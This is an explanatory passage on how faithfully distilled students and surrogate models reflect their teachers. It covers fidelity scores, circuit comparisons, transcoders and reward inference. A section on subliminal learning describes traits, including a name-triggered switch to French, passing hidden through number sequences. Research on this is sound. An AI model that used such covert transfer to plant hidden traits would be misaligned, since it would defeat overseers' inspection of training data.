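| Over 0.7 | 78.3% | 0.044 | 0.79 |
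| All | 100% | 0.054 | 0.74 |

The overall skill of 0.74 mostly reflects inputs far from the one being explained. At that input, the student's probability was off by 0.19 on average, enough to turn 50% into 69%. Training the student on the network's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no decisions made almost no difference. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that keeping the probabilities helped their students considerably, but those students were neural networks, and a simple local model may be unable to use the extra information.

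A score also means little if the test inputs are unrealistic. Burger altered census records with random noise, as some explanation methods do. About 73% of the altered records were impossible, mostly because they included negative capital gains or losses. Noise that preserved the correlations between features did no better. LIME's own sampler, on a different set of features, produced impossible values in only 0.2% of cases, though a separate check marked 36% of its records as unusual.

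The choice of reference also matters, because almost any student looks skilful compared with a constant guess. A student of another teacher, as in Stanton and colleagues' experiment, or a simple model trained on the true outcomes would be a much stricter reference.

### A close match that misses the teacher's advantage

Eshbaugh made the second kind of comparison. He trained a neural network to predict people's medical insurance costs, fitted a linear student to the network, and separately trained a linear model on the true costs. He measured both fidelity and accuracy by R², a kind of skill score that uses the average as its reference.

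The student's fidelity was 0.92. On the true costs, the network scored 0.87, the ordinary linear model 0.78 and the student 0.67, so the student did worse than a model trained without the network. The student also can't explain why the network beats a linear model, because the difference lies in what a linear student can't express.

The student's score is surprisingly low, however. If both linear models were the best possible fits on the same inputs, they could differ only because the network's errors were partly linear in the features. To produce a gap of 0.11, almost all of the network's total error of 0.13 would have to be linear. A linear correction would then have raised the network's score to about 0.98, which is hard to believe. Differences between the training and test data may account for some of the gap. The low score doesn't affect the main point, since even the best linear student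 would have scored only about 0.78.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on Californian house prices, using only districts in the middle 80% of incomes. In those districts, the linear student's fidelity was about 0.65, and its typical error on the true prices was 0.72, compared with 0.52 for the network. In the richest districts, the network was much less accurate, with an error of 0.93 compared with the student's 0.84, but fidelity was still about 0.65. In the poorest districts, fidelity fell to 0.29 although the network's accuracy hardly changed.

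### Different students from the same teacher

Many different students can match the same teacher well. In *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022) measured how much the explanation depends on the sample used to fit the student. Their teacher was a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, which predicted whether a breast lump was malignant. They fitted a tree of depth three to its predictions on 1,000 generated patients, then repeated this 100 times with the same teacher and new patients. They counted two trees as the same if both tested the same features in the same positions.

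The most common tree appeared in only 44 of the 100 runs. In at least 27 of the others, the tree's first question was whether the lump had a clear edge instead of whether it had an irregular shape. On a second breast-cancer data set with 30 features, the most common tree appeared in 11 runs.

Zhou and colleagues' remedy is to generate more inputs until the winner is clear. Suppose the best tree beats a rival by an average loss of d, and the difference between their losses varies from input to input with standard deviation σ. For the same tree to win again in at least 95% of repeats, the number of inputs n must satisfy

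n > 2 × 1.645² × σ² / d².

The factor of 2 appears because both the original sample and the repeat vary by chance. Suppose one tree matches the teacher one percentage point more often than another, and exactly one of the two matches the teacher on 4% of inputs. Then σ² is about 0.04, and the analyst needs about 2,160 inputs. If the lead is only a tenth of a percentage point, she needs over 200,000.

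The full method adds up the risk from every rival tree and keeps generating inputs until the total is below 5% or the sample reaches 100,000. With this method, the most common tree appeared in all 100 runs on the first data set and in 94 on the second. The method also worked for rule lists and, less reliably, for formulas. But it made no difference for trees of depth seven on the second data set, because too many trees matched the teacher about equally well, and separating them would have taken more inputs than the computer could handle.

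Stability is useful, but a stable explanation can still be false. If the bank's analyst had no postcode column, a large enough sample of ordinary applicants would give her the income tree every time. When two trees with different reasons are nearly tied, always reporting only the one that is ahead by a tenth of a point hides the tie. Showing both would often be more informative.

Burger's results suggest that local students often match their teacher equally well while giving different explanations. He fitted LIME-style explanations for 250 census records, then refitted them with new samples from the same neighbourhoods. The most important feature changed in 8% of cases, and in 20% when he also shuffled each feature independently. The average squared gap between student and teacher on nearby real records stayed within 0.0064 to 0.0066 throughout, so fidelity gave no reason to prefer one explanation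 over another.

Language models add another source of variation, because a teacher may answer the same question differently each time. Cui and Pei (2026), in *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, note that researchers usually record only one answer per question. They find that students trained separately this way differ from one another, while each student's own answers vary less than the teacher's. In linear regression, they prove that the variance between students grows in proportion to the noise in the teacher's outputs. Averaging k answers to each question divides that noise by k. An analyst studying a chatbot should therefore record several answers to each question, or she may explain one random sample of answers rather than how the chatbot generally answers.

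### Lower fidelity for some groups of people

A student can also match its teacher closely for one group of people and poorly for another, which an average doesn't show. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested for this on four data sets, covering income, law students' bar exam results, deaths in intensive care and reoffending. They trained a neural network on each and fitted three kinds of student: LIME's local linear models, additive curves and a small tree. The table gives the average difference in fidelity between groups, in percentage points.

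| Prediction | Groups | LIME | Additive curves | Tree |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 | Two sexes | 20.6 | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Passing the bar exam | Five races | 12.2 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| Death in intensive care | Two sexes | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Reoffending | Two races | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.3 |

For the bar exam, LIME's fidelity was 21.4 points lower for the worst-served racial group than on average. The models in these tests had no direct access to anyone's race or sex. The gaps for reoffending and intensive care were small, so an analyst can't tell whether a gap is large without comparing fidelity across groups.

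The group with the worst explanations can be the larger one. On the income data, LIME's fidelity for the sex with worse explanations was 6.9 points below the overall average, about a third of the gap between the sexes. This implies that this sex made up about two-thirds of the records.

Simpler explanations tended to widen the gaps. LIME's gaps grew when it used fewer features. Balagopalan and colleagues also tried retraining LIME with more weight on the inputs it had got wrong, which narrowed the gaps on three of the four data sets but did not close them. Giving each group equal numbers in the training data mostly didn't narrow the gaps for trees. Part of the cause seems to be that other features reveal a person's group. When the researchers used only features that carried almost no information about sex, the intensive-care gaps for trees and additive curves fell to between 0 and 0.6 points.

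These gaps matter most when someone uses the student to judge whether the teacher is fair. A common test compares a model's approval rates for two groups. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that the student's gap in approval rates differs from the teacher's by exactly the difference between the groups' average errors, where an error is the student's output minus the teacher's.

A student can match a network equally often for two groups and still misrepresent the gap between their approval rates, because wrong approvals and wrong declines cancel out in those rates. Suppose a network approves 60% of men and 60% of women, and a student matches its decisions for 90% of each group. Among men, the student wrongly approves 5% and wrongly declines 5%, so it still approves 60%. Among women, all the mismatches are wrong declines, so it approves only 50%. Anyone who judged the network by this student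 would see a ten-point gap that does not exist. Similar errors could also make a biased network look fair.

### What agreement can establish

A fidelity score estimates how often the student will predict the teacher correctly, and a clear mismatch shows that the student is not a complete description of the teacher. The estimate holds only for inputs like those in the test. Simplified versions of transformers, the networks behind language models, can match the originals on familiar inputs but differ from them on unfamiliar ones. Agreement also doesn't establish that two models work in the same way. Lanzillotta and colleagues compared the internal features of teachers and students and found that distillation made them more alike in image classifiers. In language models, distillation improved the students' predictions, but their features were often less like the teacher's than those of students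 trained without it.

### Rudin's argument against explaining black boxes

If students never match their teachers perfectly, perhaps nobody should rely on them for important decisions. Rudin makes this case, and her argument has five main steps:

1. An explanation of a black box is a second model that is supposed to reproduce most of its behaviour.
2. If the second model matched the black box completely, people could use it alone and would not need the black box.
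3. If it does not match completely, some explanations are wrong. At 90% agreement, a tenth of them are.
4. Nobody can be sure which explanations are wrong, so nobody can trust them, or the black box.
5. A readable model can usually make the decisions about as well, at least when the data consist of meaningful features such as age or income.

Rudin concludes that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions from the start.

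The second step is convincing for a global student, at least when the user is free to replace the teacher. The teacher may still be useful for training the student, as it was for TREPAN, but it has no role after that. The step doesn't apply to local students. Many neural networks compute a score that is exactly linear within a small region around almost any input, so a linear student can agree perfectly with the network in that region while the network is still needed everywhere else.

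The third and fourth steps overstate the problem of a student disagreeing with its teacher about a particular applicant. The bank can detect the disagreement by running both models and then withhold the explanation. The steps understate the more serious errors, which occur when the outputs match but the reasons differ, as with the income student. Rudin herself considers this the more important problem.

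A black box may also be trustworthy even when its explanations aren't. A bank can check a network's accuracy on past loans without any explanation. But it can't easily use those loans to check whether the network will keep working when the bank's applicants change, and an accurate explanation of the network's decisions would help with that.

The fifth step is an empirical claim, and whether it holds depends on the field. Rudin's main evidence from her own work is a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid. On a fixed data set, the algorithms' accuracy differed by at most 1%, but readable models helped her team find errors in the data, which improved accuracy much more. She had not yet met a high-stakes problem that required a black box. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* replies that readable models cannot adequately handle many real problems, and cites an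 argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if it is opaque. A bank with a table of loan applications can settle the question by training both kinds of model and comparing them, and it would be odd to explain a black box before doing so.

Another reply is that approximations can still be informative. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) compares students to scientific models, which often leave things out on purpose and still help people understand the world. The comparison is reasonable if users know where the approximation fails. Engineers know roughly when they can ignore air resistance, but someone who receives a LIME explanation rarely learns how closely the student matches its teacher near her own case. The comparison would be fair if users received information such as Burger's scores by distance and Balagopalan and colleagues'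 scores by group.

Fitting a student to a teacher's outputs makes the student respond to what the teacher has learned, as Tan and colleagues' test with bicycle rentals showed, though not always for the same reasons. The view that any correspondence between an explanation and the system's reasoning is a matter of chance is therefore too strong. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) attributes this view to some critics, who go further than Rudin.

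### When the auditor cannot replace the model

Rudin's advice is for people who can choose which model to use, but an auditor usually can't, because the model belongs to someone else. Rudin counts proprietary models as black boxes, including ones that would be simple enough to read if the owner published them. The second step of her argument is not persuasive for such a model, because a readable student that matched it perfectly would let an auditor examine a rule that the company keeps secret.

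An auditor who treats an imperfect student as the company's model may conclude that the model does something it doesn't, as critics allege ProPublica did in its analysis of COMPAS, or may miss something it does. It is safer to use the student to find suspicious patterns and then test for them in the company's model, as Tan and colleagues did with their credit model.

*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that when people affected by a decision challenge a LIME explanation of it, they are challenging an approximation built by a different system, not the model that made the decision.

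It also matters who provides the explanation. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) considers companies whose interests conflict with those of the people they explain decisions to. Since many local explanations fit about equally well, a company can choose the one that suits it, and outsiders can't detect this. The paper concludes that testing the decisions directly is usually better than testing the explanations.

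To test a system directly, an auditor must know what to test, and a student she has fitted herself can help her work that out. In the bank's case, two applications that differed only in postcode could expose the rule, but an auditor who had only the income student would have no reason to send them.

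## Experiments that compare internal computation

An auditor who could examine the internal computation of the bank's network, instead of only sending it applications, could test the income student more directly. She could check whether the network and the tree respond to the same facts about an applicant. She could also find the part of the network that represents income, alter it, and see whether the decision changes as the tree predicts. If the tree predicted a change and the decision stayed the same, the tree would be wrong about how the network decides, even for applicants to whom both models give the same decision.

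Most of these experiments use neural networks as students, because researchers can compare their parts with the teacher's. A decision tree has less in common with its teacher, so it is unlikely to match the teacher's internal computation any better.

### Comparing what the models respond to

An *attribution* gives each input a number for how much it contributed to an output. One way to compute it is to change the input and measure how much the output changes. Changing an applicant's postcode can flip the network's verdict but never the income student's, so the two models' attributions differ even when their verdicts are the same.

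Hewa Dehigahawattage, Nandakishor and Palaniswami (2026), in *Learning to Reason*, trained students to match attributions of this kind. Their models classify recordings, such as light spectra of coffee samples, and they score each stretch of a recording by

importance = KL(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | X̃)).

X is the recording, and X̃ is the same recording with the stretch being scored replaced by one from another class. P(Y | X) is the model's set of class probabilities, and KL measures how much two such sets differ. The part of the spectrum related to caffeine helps distinguish Arabica from Robusta, so swapping it should change the output a lot. Students trained to match the teacher's scores also agreed with its predictions more often. Their attributions were closer to the teacher's even when measured with a second method, based on gradients, that was not used in training.

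Ordinary distillation has no such target. Czufarow and Babin (2026), in *Transferring Visual Explanations*, distilled a 152-layer image classifier, ResNet-152, into a 34-layer one that had already trained on the same images. They tried five settings, varying the weight of the teacher's probabilities relative to the true labels and how much they flattened those probabilities. They made heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction and measured how much of the heat fell inside outlines that people had drawn around the objects.

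For fine-grained heatmaps, this share was lower than the undistilled student's in all five settings, by between about 8% and 20.5%. The largest drop came when the teacher's probabilities had 90% of the weight. A second fine-grained score, which counts only the hottest pixels, rose in two settings, and coarse heatmaps sometimes improved too. But Czufarow and Babin compared the heatmaps with the outlines, not with the teacher's heatmaps. If the teacher recognised boats partly by the water, a student that copied it perfectly would also score badly. Their result therefore shows that distillation changed what the student responds to, but not whether it brought the student closer to the teacher.

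Attributions can also miss differences in internal computation, and better heatmaps would not fix this. The two programs that add up the numbers from 1 to n respond identically to every change in n, so their attributions are the same even though their steps differ.

### GPT-2 and its smaller student

GPT-2 is an early *transformer* language model. It splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through 12 layers. Each layer has 12 *attention heads*, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a *multilayer perceptron* (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. A *circuit* is the set of heads and MLPs that performs most of the computation for a particular task. DistilGPT-2, a student of GPT-2, has half as many layers.

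In *Distilled Circuits*, Haskins and Adams (2025) compared the two models' circuits for continuing a sequence such as "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2." They disabled one head at a time by replacing its output with its average over scrambled prompts. They then measured how much this reduced the model's preference for the correct next number over the last number in the prompt.

| What the head does | Teacher's head | Reduction | Student's head | Reduction |
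| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detects similar elements | Layer 1, head 5 | 28% | None found | – |
| Detects the numbers | Layer 4, head 4 | 33% | Layer 2, head 4 | 88% |
| Moves them to the end of the text | Layer 7, head 11 | 42% | Layer 3, head 11 | 73% |
| Looks up the last number to find the next | Layer 9, head 1 | 35% | Layer 4, head 1 | 78% |

The student goes through most of the same steps as GPT-2 in fewer layers, but it depends much more on each head. Haskins and Adams think this is because it has no room for backup heads. The student also seems to do in one MLP what GPT-2 does in two.

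Each matched pair of heads in the table has the same number, even though heads within a layer have no natural order. *What Survives Distillation?* (Faumi and Sumanathilaka, 2026) notes that the student began as a copy of every other layer of GPT-2. The student's heads therefore probably resemble GPT-2's because they are GPT-2's own heads, which distillation left in place. A tree that learns only from a network's outputs does not start with parts copied from the network, and the table is weak evidence that matching outputs leads a student to adopt its teacher's method.

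Faumi and Sumanathilaka examined the same pair of models on two other tasks. In the first, the model is given text such as "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 ranks the right name above the other 94.8% of the time. DistilGPT-2 does so only 35.2% of the time, which is worse than guessing. GPT-2's circuit for this task has 26 heads, 19 of them in the second half of the model. They include *name movers*, which attend to the correct name and copy it to the output. The researchers found no such head in DistilGPT-2.

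The student did much better on the second task, which is to continue a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The student was right 87.3% of the time, compared with 94.0% for GPT-2. Its layer-4 head 1 attends to almost the same tokens as GPT-2's layer-9 head 1, with a correlation of 0.945. Haskins and Adams matched the same pair of heads on their number sequences.

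Faumi and Sumanathilaka also used *activation patching* on both models. They ran each model on an altered prompt, inserted one head's activity from the original prompt, and measured how much of the correct behaviour this restored. Patching the two heads that encode the starting year restored 61% and 56% of that behaviour in GPT-2, and 52% and 47% in the student. They did not verify the rest of the chain this way, so the evidence for the layer-4 head is mostly its attention pattern. Attention patterns can be misleading. On the task with names, one student head's attention had a correlation of 0.78 with that of a name mover, but the head did not favour the correct name.

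The results suggest that a circuit survives if its steps fit into the student's layers, but this is still a guess because the experiments covered only two circuits and one pair of models.

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so Haskins and Adams also proposed an automatic *alignment score*. It pairs each part of the teacher with the most similar part of the student, then averages

S × (1 − |I_T − I_S|)

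over the pairs. S is how similar the two parts' activity is. I_T and I_S are the parts' influence on the task, each as a share of the largest influence in its own model.

GPT-2 and DistilGPT-2 score 0.945 on number sequences, 0.940 on the same task with number words, and 0.918 on names. But Haskins and Adams report average preferences that imply DistilGPT-2, the student, favours the wrong answer on the last two tasks. The scores are probably high because most parts have little influence on any one task, so most pairs agree even if the important ones differ. Even GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a student of a different model, score 0.765. An analyst would learn more from the few pairs with the most influence.

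### Simplified copies of a transformer

An analyst can also build the second model by simplifying the original, which keeps most of the parts the same. A common method keeps only the main directions in which the original's internal activity varies. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such simplified copies still behave like the original on new kinds of input.

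They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to 10 deep. After "( [ ] { }", for example, only the first bracket is still open, so the next closing bracket must be ")". The models learned to compute the nesting depth at each position in the first layer, then use it in the second to find the most recent unclosed bracket. To find it, an attention head compares the current position's *query* with each earlier position's *key*, both lists of numbers, and attends most where the two match best.

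Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's keys and queries using 1,000 training sequences. In one version, they kept only the few directions that captured the most variation. In another, they replaced each key and query with the nearest of a small set of typical ones. A third version, *one-hot attention*, kept the keys and queries unchanged but put all of the attention on the best match.

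The copies were tested on closing brackets at least 10 positions from their opening brackets. When the nesting pattern was familiar from training, a copy with four-dimensional keys and queries matched the full model's predictions nearly 100% of the time. On new patterns, the full model was still almost always right, but the copy's predictions differed considerably, so someone who studied the copy would have wrongly expected the full model to fail.

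The copy with one-hot attention led to the opposite mistake. It matched the original on new patterns but did slightly better when brackets were nested more deeply than in training, where the original was right about 75% of the time. In some of these cases, the original attended most to the correct bracket but too much to others, and one-hot attention removed this cause of error.

The copies with fewer dimensions seem to keep coarse facts, such as whether the depth is odd or even, and lose finer ones. At familiar depths, an eight-dimensional copy made the same kind of mistake as the original, attending to brackets two levels too high or too low, but beyond depth 10 its mistakes were different. Adding deeper sequences to the data used for simplifying might help, but this method would still discard features that vary little, even if they matter a great deal.

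Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained to predict the next character of Java code. They simplified one attention head at a time and measured how often the model's prediction stayed the same, counting only cases where the original prediction was right. Agreement was lower on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, but it was not lower on Java with deeper nesting. The gap was widest for names that had appeared earlier in the code. Simplifying one head reduced agreement on these names to 75% in Java and to as low as 61% in the other languages. That head appears to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what came next.

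These models were tiny by today's standards, and the researchers simplified only one part at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could cause larger gaps.

### Students of a model's parts

In larger language models, researchers often train a separate student for each MLP. A *transcoder* receives the same input as the MLP and learns to reproduce its output, but it has to do so with a small number of active *features*. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) gives a typical version:

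z = TopK(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here x is the MLP's input, z lists the activity of the features, and ŷ is the transcoder's output. W_enc, W_dec, b_enc and b_dec are learned numbers. TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Training mainly minimises

‖ŷ − y‖² / Var(y),

the squared gap from the MLP's true output y, relative to how much y varies. An analyst can then look at which inputs activate a feature and give it a name.

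Swapping every MLP for its transcoder gives a *replacement model*, in which the analyst can trace how one feature leads to another. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement model for a language model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same next token as the original 98.7% of the time. The test used 50 prompts for each stage of one kind of task, so this high score has the same limits as any other fidelity score.

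Transcoders also trade readability for fidelity. *DifFRACT* (2026) trained them on two image generators. In the part of the model that handles the image, the normalised error was 0.04 to 0.23 for one generator, with 137 to 584 features active per token, and 0.013 to 0.062 for the other, with 867 to 2,986 active. The more exact transcoders would give a reader several times as many features to follow. Errors can also build up, because each transcoder trains on the original model's activity but, in the replacement model, receives activity that earlier transcoders have distorted. *DifFRACT* therefore tests the models with all 32 MLPs replaced at once as well.

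An analyst can remove the errors for a single prompt by recording the gap y − ŷ at each MLP and adding it back as a fixed correction. The corrected model then gives exactly the original's output on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the corrections guarantee the match. The corrections have no interpretation, and the larger they are, the less the features explain. They also stop being exact when the prompt changes.

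A transcoder with small errors could still compute its outputs from features that the original MLP lacks. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tests how well six transcoders for Gemma language models with 4 to 27 billion parameters reproduce the MLP's slopes, meaning how each output responds to a small change in each input. Many transcoder features were close copies of single MLP neurons, and these accounted for almost all of the match. The remaining features scored only about 0.1, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, except in the last few layers. In late layers, the full transcoders scored 0.1 to 0.2 lower than a simplified MLP that kept its own neurons.

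So the features that are new in a transcoder, which an analyst might find the most interesting, contribute little to how it imitates the MLP. They could be artifacts of the transcoder, or they could matter for larger changes in the input, which slopes do not measure.

*Sparse autoencoders* describe a model's activity at one point in the network using sparse features, instead of imitating an MLP. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) points out that sparse autoencoders with different random starting values can learn different features of the same model, which limits their use as a stand-in for it. Zhou and colleagues' trees had a similar problem. An analyst can guard against it by checking whether a feature appears in several training runs, and by adding or removing the feature in the original model to see whether the behaviour changes as predicted. *Understanding AI from the Inside*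 (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists the fidelity of such proxies among the field's open problems.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A student that is a language model can become more like its teacher in ways that aren't visible in the training data. Cloud and colleagues described this effect, *subliminal learning*, in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The experimenter instructs the teacher to love cats, then asks it to continue sequences of three-digit numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains anything else. The experimenter then trains a second copy of the same model on the numbers, without the instruction, and this copy often names the cat as its favourite animal.

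Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise Cloud and colleagues' theory, which relies on a shared starting model. A simple version goes as follows. Suppose the teacher's parameters differ from the student's by a small amount Δ. On any input, their outputs then differ by about JΔ, where J lists the slope of each output with respect to each parameter. A small training step that reduces the squared gap moves the student's parameters in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this direction and Δ is

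Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which is never negative. Training on any input, even a list of numbers, therefore moves the student's parameters towards the teacher's or leaves them where they are. If the two began as different models, the same parameter can do different things in each, and the argument fails.

Tang and colleagues tested how much the shared start matters, using the small language models Pythia and OLMo. They counted the students that ended up more likely to name the teacher's animal than every control student. The control students had trained on numbers from teachers with no preference for that animal.

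| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

The first four rows are for Pythia. The teacher and student don't have to start from the same model, but the effect is rarer and much weaker when they don't. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers. A student from a different model family, Llama, named it in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training.

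Tang and colleagues found no consistent advantage for a shared start when students learned from the teacher's probabilities instead of its chosen tokens. These students can learn from the probabilities the teacher gives to animal names, even if no animal appears in the text. Removing those names from the training loss greatly reduced the effect.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, intervened on matching parts of a teacher and a student model to find out what the teacher passes to the student. Instructing the teacher to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and training the student on numbers the teacher then writes shifts the student's activity in nearly the same direction. When they removed this direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of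 the preference. When they reset the student's activity along its own learned direction to its value before training, more than half of the preference disappeared. These results are much better evidence of a shared mechanism than two models giving the same answer.

A student can learn more than a single direction accounts for. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random network, then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text with all digits removed. The student reached an R² of 0.38 on the prediction task, compared with 0.92 for the teacher and 0.27 for the best linear formula. Adding one well-chosen direction to an untrained copy worked about as well on familiar inputs, with an R² of 0.39, but on unfamiliar inputs it reached only 0.11, compared with the student's 0.29.

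Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it vanished when they trained all of the student's parameters instead of a small add-on, but Tang and colleagues still found it in a smaller model. The effect can also depend on the prompt's wording. In Nief and colleagues' experiments, one student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the prompt opened with the same instructions as in training, and in 13.0% when the prompt had no instructions.

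A student of this kind can have a trait that no inspection of its training data would reveal, and that trait may come from the teacher or from the starting model. Researchers can tell which by training a control student on an unmodified model's answers to the same questions. Even with this control, the student may be an inexact guide to the teacher. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) found that students sometimes develop preferences similar to the teacher's but not the same.

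If a student lacks a trait, that is weak evidence that its teacher lacks it too. The student might have started from a different model than the teacher did, or the trait might appear only under conditions nobody tested. In one experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt included a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with a woman's name and to none with a man's name, so a test without women's names would have missed the trait.

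A readable student such as a decision tree shares no starting parameters with a language model, so it cannot pick up the teacher's traits this way. A tree fitted to the cat-loving teacher's numbers might show which digits the teacher produces most often, but it would contain nothing about cats.

### Looking for an agent's goal inside it

An inferred reward function has no heads or layers to match with an agent's, but an analyst can still ask whether the agent represents the goal that its behaviour suggests, and whether it uses that representation to act. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked both questions about GPT-OSS-20B, an open language model from OpenAI, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a text map of a grid with walls and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

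The agent's behaviour mostly fitted the goal. It chose a best possible move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest, and rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. But some of its mistakes were systematic. When the researchers added a key that opened nothing, the agent picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. An analyst who fitted a reward function to these moves might well conclude that the agent values keys, although its instructions gave it no reason to. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

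They then trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a fact from a model's internal activity. Using activity from just before the model began to reason, a probe correctly identified the contents of about 70% to 75% of squares. On average, it placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions. A simpler, linear probe identified only 39% of squares on the grids where the first probe scored best, so the activity contains the information but not in an easily readable form. After the model had reasoned, probes recovered the map less accurately and predicted the model's next move more accurately.

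Analysts using inverse reinforcement learning usually have to assume that the agent's beliefs are correct, a problem that a decoded map could help with. Arghal and colleagues judged each move against the map they had decoded instead of the real one. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded one, which suggests that the agent was often pursuing the goal with a faulty map. However, two of the four possible moves are often equally good on an open grid, so some wrong moves would count as right by chance even if the decoded map were inaccurate. Overall, the decoded maps fitted the agent's moves slightly worse than the real grids did, at 82.5% against about 87%. The researchers think this is because they reduced a blurred position to a single square. Allowing several candidate squares raised the figure above that for the real grids, but also gave each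 move more chances to count as right.

They also tried to change the agent's moves by inserting activity from a grid in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. If the agent acts on the map that the probe reads, changing the map should change its moves. Replacing the activity in one layer at the positions where the probes had worked had no effect. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced the activity in every layer, either at the tokens that describe the grid or at the token just before the move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is close to showing it a different grid, so this result does not show where the goal is represented or how the agent uses it.

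## Experiments that recover a known reward from language models

An analyst who infers a reward function usually has no known reward to check it against. With language models, researchers can create one by tuning a model on a reward they chose. They tune a base model to score highly on a reward model, such as a classifier that scores text for toxicity. They then infer a reward function from the answers of the base and tuned models, without using the reward model, and compare the inferred function with the original.

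The setting is also simpler than most, because the prompt can be treated as the state and the whole answer as a single action that ends the episode. The analyst then doesn't have to assume transition probabilities or a discount factor, which could be wrong.

### Why the change in behaviour reveals the reward

RLHF normally includes a penalty for drifting away from the base model. For a prompt x and an answer y, let π₀(y | x) be the base model's probability of giving that answer and π(y | x) the tuned model's. Training looks for the π that maximises

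E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

E is an average over the tuned model's answers. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over the same answers and measures how far the tuned model has drifted from π₀. The coefficient β sets the size of the penalty for this drift.

The best policy turns out to be

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, take the logarithm of both sides and solve for the reward:

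R(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x).

Putting this in place of R turns the quantity that training maximises into

β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

The first term is the same for every π. The second is never positive, and it is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best choice. If training reaches π*, the reward is β times the log ratio of the tuned model's probability to the base model's, plus a constant for each prompt. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the same formula, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) points out that it holds for any reward, including the true one.

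Suppose the base model answers a prompt politely half the time and rudely half the time, and the tuned model is polite 90% of the time. With β = 0.1, the polite answer's reward exceeds the rude one's by

0.1 × [log(0.9/0.5) − log(0.1/0.5)] ≈ 0.22.

If the base model had already been polite 90% of the time, the same tuned model would imply no difference in reward. An analyst who looked only at the tuned model would mistakenly attribute its politeness to the reward.

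The constant β log Z(x) drops out when she compares two answers to the same prompt, but it prevents her from comparing answers to different prompts. If she doesn't know β, she can recover the reward only up to scale. Developers often stop training well before the optimum, so the log ratio only roughly matches the training reward, even though it describes the tuned model exactly.

She doesn't need the models' probabilities, because she can estimate the log ratio from samples. Suppose she receives two answers to a prompt, one from each model, in random order. The odds that y₁ rather than y₂ came from the tuned model are

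[π(y₁)π₀(y₂)] / [π(y₂)π₀(y₁)] = exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂))/β).

For the polite and rude answers, the odds are 9 to 1. If she trains a function to guess which answer came from the tuned model, and turns its scores into odds in this way, the best possible function is the reward divided by β, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt.

Even a perfect reward function will quite often fail to pick out the tuned model's answer. In the example, both models give the same kind of answer in half the pairs, and in another 5% the tuned model gives the rude answer. The true reward would therefore pick out the tuned model's answer only 70% of the time. An accuracy of 70% could mean that the inferred reward is poor or that the two models behave much alike, and the analyst can't tell which from the accuracy alone.

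### Whether the log ratio explains anything

An analyst can make any behaviour look optimal by setting the reward to the logarithm of the policy's own probabilities. Using the log ratio as the reward does much the same thing, but relative to the base model. The ratio can be calculated for any two models, even if no reward was used in training. For example, if a developer tuned a model to imitate cookbooks, the ratio would be high for words about baking. It is therefore fair to object that such a "reward" only restates how the behaviour changed.

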